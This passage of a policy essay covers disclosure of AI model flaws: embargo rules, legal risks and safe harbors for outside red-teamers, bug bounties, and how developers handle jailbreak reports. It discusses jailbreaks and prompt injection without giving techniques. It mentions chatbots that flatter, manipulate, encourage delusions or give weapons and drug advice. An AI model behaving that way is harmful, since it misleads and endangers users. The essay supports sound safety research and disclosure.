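The first is security vulnerabilities, which are problems that people widely agree are undesirable, that attackers could use to cause concrete harm soon, and that have a specific, feasible fix. A small minority of jailbreaks qualify, such as universal ones. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to more time and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. It may also tell other developers if the flaw could transfer to their models.

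Most other problems count as behavioral flaws, including flattery, manipulation and bad responses to people in a mental health crisis. For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. It considers whether the developer is likely to fix the flaw in time and whether the public would be safer knowing about it immediately. For instance, if a chatbot encourages delusions, users who hear about it can switch to another product.

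The boundary works poorly for a dangerous jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix, because such a jailbreak fails the third test for a security vulnerability. Transluce makes an exception that lets it withhold details that would mainly help malicious actors, especially for models with downloadable weights. In the imagined case, Transluce could disclose that the jailbreak exists without publishing the prompts for B's model.

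Longpre and Appel leave room for a similar distinction, since they call for set disclosure periods only for "sensitive flaws". Using one broad category makes sense when taking in reports, because reporters shouldn't have to work out which kind of flaw they have found, but it is a poor basis for deciding on embargoes. FLARE-AI's second question, which asks whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, would be a reasonable first test of whether a report needs an embargo.

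Embargoes for ordinary software are getting shorter. From January 1, 2027, Anthropic will give other organizations 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious bugs it finds in their software. Anthropic explains in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) that AI can speed up repairs and also makes it more likely that someone else will find the same bug. For the imagined jailbreak, 30 days would have been enough for A and C, which needed three weeks, but not for B.

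## Legal protection and rewards for outside researchers

Anyone who reports a flaw has to explain how they found it, which can mean admitting that they broke the company's terms. Usage policies generally forbid people from seeking harmful answers, even as a test. Longpre and Appel warn that a company could also read bans on "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" broadly enough to cover research. A tester who used a script to ask a chatbot 200 questions about drugs might break such a rule.

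A company could close an outside tester's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper keeps most cases anonymous, but it describes an artist whose tests found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended the artist repeatedly, without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, and its bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

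The company could also sue for breach of its terms or under two federal laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covers people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Some violations of either law are crimes. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

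There is much stronger evidence that companies ban researchers' accounts than that they sue researchers. Longpre and colleagues' example of a legal threat in generative AI involves two large organizations. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Still, fear of a lawsuit can change what people study. In informal discussions, researchers described choosing milder topics or sharing results only with close contacts. Many worked on Meta's Llama 2, partly because they could download it and had no account to lose. These discussions may understate the problem because they left out anyone whom the risks had deterred completely. But the participants wanted more protection, which gave them a reason to stress the need for it.

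### The attempt to get a copyright exemption

More than 350 AI researchers and professionals signed an open letter asking for legal protection, according to the *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) from the Hacking Policy Council (HPC), an advocacy group, and Joint Academic Researchers. The open letter was evidence in a case before the US Copyright Office, which considers exemptions from Section 1201 every three years. Security researchers already had an exemption. The original petition asked for one to study bias in generative AI, and supporters including HackerOne and HPC wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too.

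The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) sets out the arguments for and against an exemption. Supporters said that account requirements, limits on the number of prompts and safety filters obstructed research. Opponents replied that the real obstacle was the terms of service, and the Office had no power over those. The groups that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared that a broad exemption would cover disc players with AI in them. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of the research.

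The Office refused the exemption in October 2024. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But she found researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their online services, which an exemption from Section 1201 would not change. She suggested that Congress might want to act. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an Office official saying the refusal was not a statement about the policy behind the research.

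The reasoning helped researchers in one respect. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Office does not think Section 1201 covers jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, or getting around limits on how fast a user can send prompts. A company that threatened a researcher under Section 1201 for any of these would have a weak case. Section 1201 probably still applies to someone who breaks encryption to study bias, and the Office's view does not affect the CFAA.

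The next decision will come in 2027 at the earliest. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives March 22, 2027, as the last deadline for comments on new exemptions. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists the security research exemption, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every exemption on that list except one for repairing medical devices. A new petition for AI research would have to show that Section 1201 itself impedes the research, which supporters failed to do in 2024.

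### What a safe harbor would promise

If the main obstacle is a company's control of its own service, the company can remove much of that obstacle. Longpre and Appel propose that companies promise not to take legal action against a researcher unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the rules of engagement. Under this wording researchers would not have to prove their good intentions, and the company could still sue someone who stole data.

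The 2024 paper offers model language for such a promise. The company would waive any terms that forbid the testing, treat the testing as authorized under the CFAA, and bring no claim under Section 1201. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its own safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the paper, although the paper describes that wording as somewhat unclear about what it covers.

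A legal safe harbor gives researchers little protection if the company alone decides who has followed its rules. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider the removal of that discretion the most important condition of a safe harbor. Otherwise a company could withdraw protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it.

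A company that has promised not to sue can still close accounts, so the paper proposes a separate "technical safe harbor". The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith research, hear appeals openly, and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. This is harder to carry out than a promise not to sue, because a safety test and a real attempt at misuse can look identical in the company's logs. To help with this, universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the access they grant. That would suit a university lab but not a patient who comes across dangerous advice by chance, and the paper acknowledges that companies might pick only friendly partners. Appeals would help more people, but in 2024 the authors found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they examined.

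### When a second company has promised nothing

Suppose the company that makes Chatbot X has adopted both safe harbors, and the tester with the 200 drug questions has followed the company's rules. The tester then asks Chatbot Y, whose maker has adopted neither, the same questions and finds the same flaw.

If a researcher tests models X and Y, which have different makers, X's maker could vouch for the researcher's conduct only in the tests on X. It cannot waive Y's terms, so Y's maker could still close the researcher's account, sue for breach of contract, or try a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

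The tester could avoid legal risk by warning Y's maker about the flaw in X without testing Y. But the warning would be only a guess that Y has the same problem, and a busy company could easily ignore it. Safe harbors that companies adopt one at a time therefore help least with transferable flaws, the ones that most need a coordination center.

A common standard would help if enough companies adopted it. In January 2026, HackerOne launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which companies can advertise with a banner on their HackerOne profile. Johnson reports that adopters commit not to take legal action and to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorized research. The tester would still need Y's maker to sign up, because otherwise its tests on Y would not be authorized. Johnson's article on the launch names no adopters, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to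 a request for comment.

### Why a law would protect more

A law could bind an AI company whether or not it had promised anything. It could also address criminal liability, which a company cannot waive. A company's statement that it authorized the testing should help a defendant charged under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because the offense depends on a lack of authorization. But it wouldn't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, and some tests, such as trying to make an image generator produce illegal pictures, may be crimes even if the company allows them. The Justice Department could extend its 2022 policy to AI research, but a later administration could reverse that. H.R. 9333, the federal bill for a flaw database, contains no safe harbor in the version the House Science Committee approved.

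State legislators have concentrated on developers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examined ten bills in seven states, and four of the bills had become law. None of the ten creates an offense for researchers, and none contains a safe harbor for authorized security research that uses an advanced AI model. Such a safe harbor would cover people who use a model to look for holes in other software, but it would not necessarily protect someone who looks for flaws in the model itself, such as the tester of Chatbot X.

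The two kinds of research do share a practical problem. Most of the bills require large developers to plan for cyberattacks, and Disclose.io infers that this gives developers another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking. Researchers who test a model's safeguards against cyberattacks send such requests, so stricter filters could lead to more bans for them too. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access without authorization, which excludes authorized tests. But Disclose.io points out that the law doesn't stop a developer from treating such a test as misuse.

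### Paying for flaws

Legal protection removes a risk for researchers but doesn't give them a reason to spend a week testing. Software companies use bug bounties to give them that reason. The company announces which systems and kinds of flaw it will pay for, usually sets rates by severity, and checks each report before paying. Google paid $12 million in bounties in 2024, according to Longpre.

Longpre and Appel want companies to extend bounties from security flaws to safety and trustworthiness flaws. A researcher who is paid for finding a way into other users' accounts, but not for finding dangerous medical advice, has a financial reason to ignore the medical advice. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, also favor flaw bounties and point to one that HackerOne supported with Anthropic. Both work for HackerOne and helped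 write *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*.

The best evidence on what companies accept comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025). The study covered 264 AI vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and examined any disclosure policies they had published by August 2025. Forty percent ran a bounty program, and another 16% took reports without paying. Some others gave only a contact address, and 36% of all vendors had no reporting channel, compared with 8% of AI model developers.

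Only 48 of the 264 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Of these, 67% offered some form of safe harbor, compared with 18% of the vendors that did not mention AI. The table shows how often policies declared some of the main types of AI flaw in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
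| Prompt injection (planting instructions that a model wrongly obeys) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but companies clearly accept reports of threats to their data and intellectual property much more readily than reports about what a model tells people. The dangerous drug advice from Chatbot X would fall under harmful output or hallucination, so the tester might find no program that would accept a report of it.

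Piao and colleagues also looked at 320 publicly reported incidents involving these vendors and found that most concerned content safety, the area that policies cover worst. This supports the case for wider bounties, although journalists and users notice an offensive answer more easily than a stolen model, so the records probably overrepresent content safety incidents.

The survey covers only written policies. In practice, a company might pay for a serious flaw that its policy excludes, or ignore one that the policy covers.

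### What the largest developers accepted in 2026

A year after the survey's data ended, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described how five leading developers handled jailbreaks.

| Developer | Route for jailbreaks in August 2026 | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty program for answers related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Paid; researchers must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement |
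| Anthropic | Bounty program for the same kinds of weapons | Paid; researchers must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic | Separate channel for jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks | Unpaid; open to anyone, with no confidentiality agreement |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form; its disclosure program excludes jailbreaks | No promise of action |
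| Meta | None; its disclosure program excludes jailbreaks | None |
| SpaceXAI | An email address for safety issues; its bounty program excludes them | None |

Piao and colleagues had placed Google and Meta among the nine vendors most supportive of AI flaw reports, so a company can welcome other flaw reports and still reject jailbreaks. Google's policy excluded them on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. The first reason makes sense in ordinary security, where the main concern is an attacker who reaches someone else's account. It fails when the model explains how to build a weapon, because the likely victims are outside the session.

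Google has also told researchers that it doesn't consider disclosure programs the right solution, because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both claims can be true, since a company might block one class quickly and still need years to make its models reliably safe. But slow progress is a poor reason to refuse reports, which would show Google where to start. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback buttons, they found nowhere to describe the method behind a jailbreak and got no acknowledgement.

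Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may also fear liability, because a record that a company knew about a danger could help someone sue it for negligence later. This motive is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no direct evidence that it has led any company to ignore a report.

### Confidentiality agreements

The case for secrecy is strongest for jailbreaks that produce weapons instructions, because the instructions remain dangerous after the company blocks the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticize the current agreements but still want researchers to keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential.

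"In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough" objects to how much else the agreements cover, and for how long. OpenAI's agreement covers all findings and communications. Anthropic's forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the program without the company's consent. Neither clearly allows a researcher to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. The public cannot learn how often safeguards fail or how quickly companies repair them. The companies also grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished standards.

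Strict terms may also drive away the people a program needs. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, many Hacker News commenters objected to the secrecy, and one who was interested in the work thought it was "a lot to ask". Forum comments are weak evidence of how many skilled testers stay away. Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market without legitimate and well-paid channels.

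Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers. This seems a better balance, because an agreement can keep the dangerous details secret without hiding that a safeguard failed.

Anthropic already allows much of this in its channel for cyberattack jailbreaks. Researchers may publish after coordinating the timing with the company and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because Anthropic set up the channel after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its hacking abilities. The type of danger may also have played a part, since a company can patch its software after an attacker learns of a hole, but nobody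 can recall instructions for a chemical weapon. That would justify keeping prompts that elicit weapons instructions secret for longer, but not forbidding researchers to warn another developer whose model gives the same answers.
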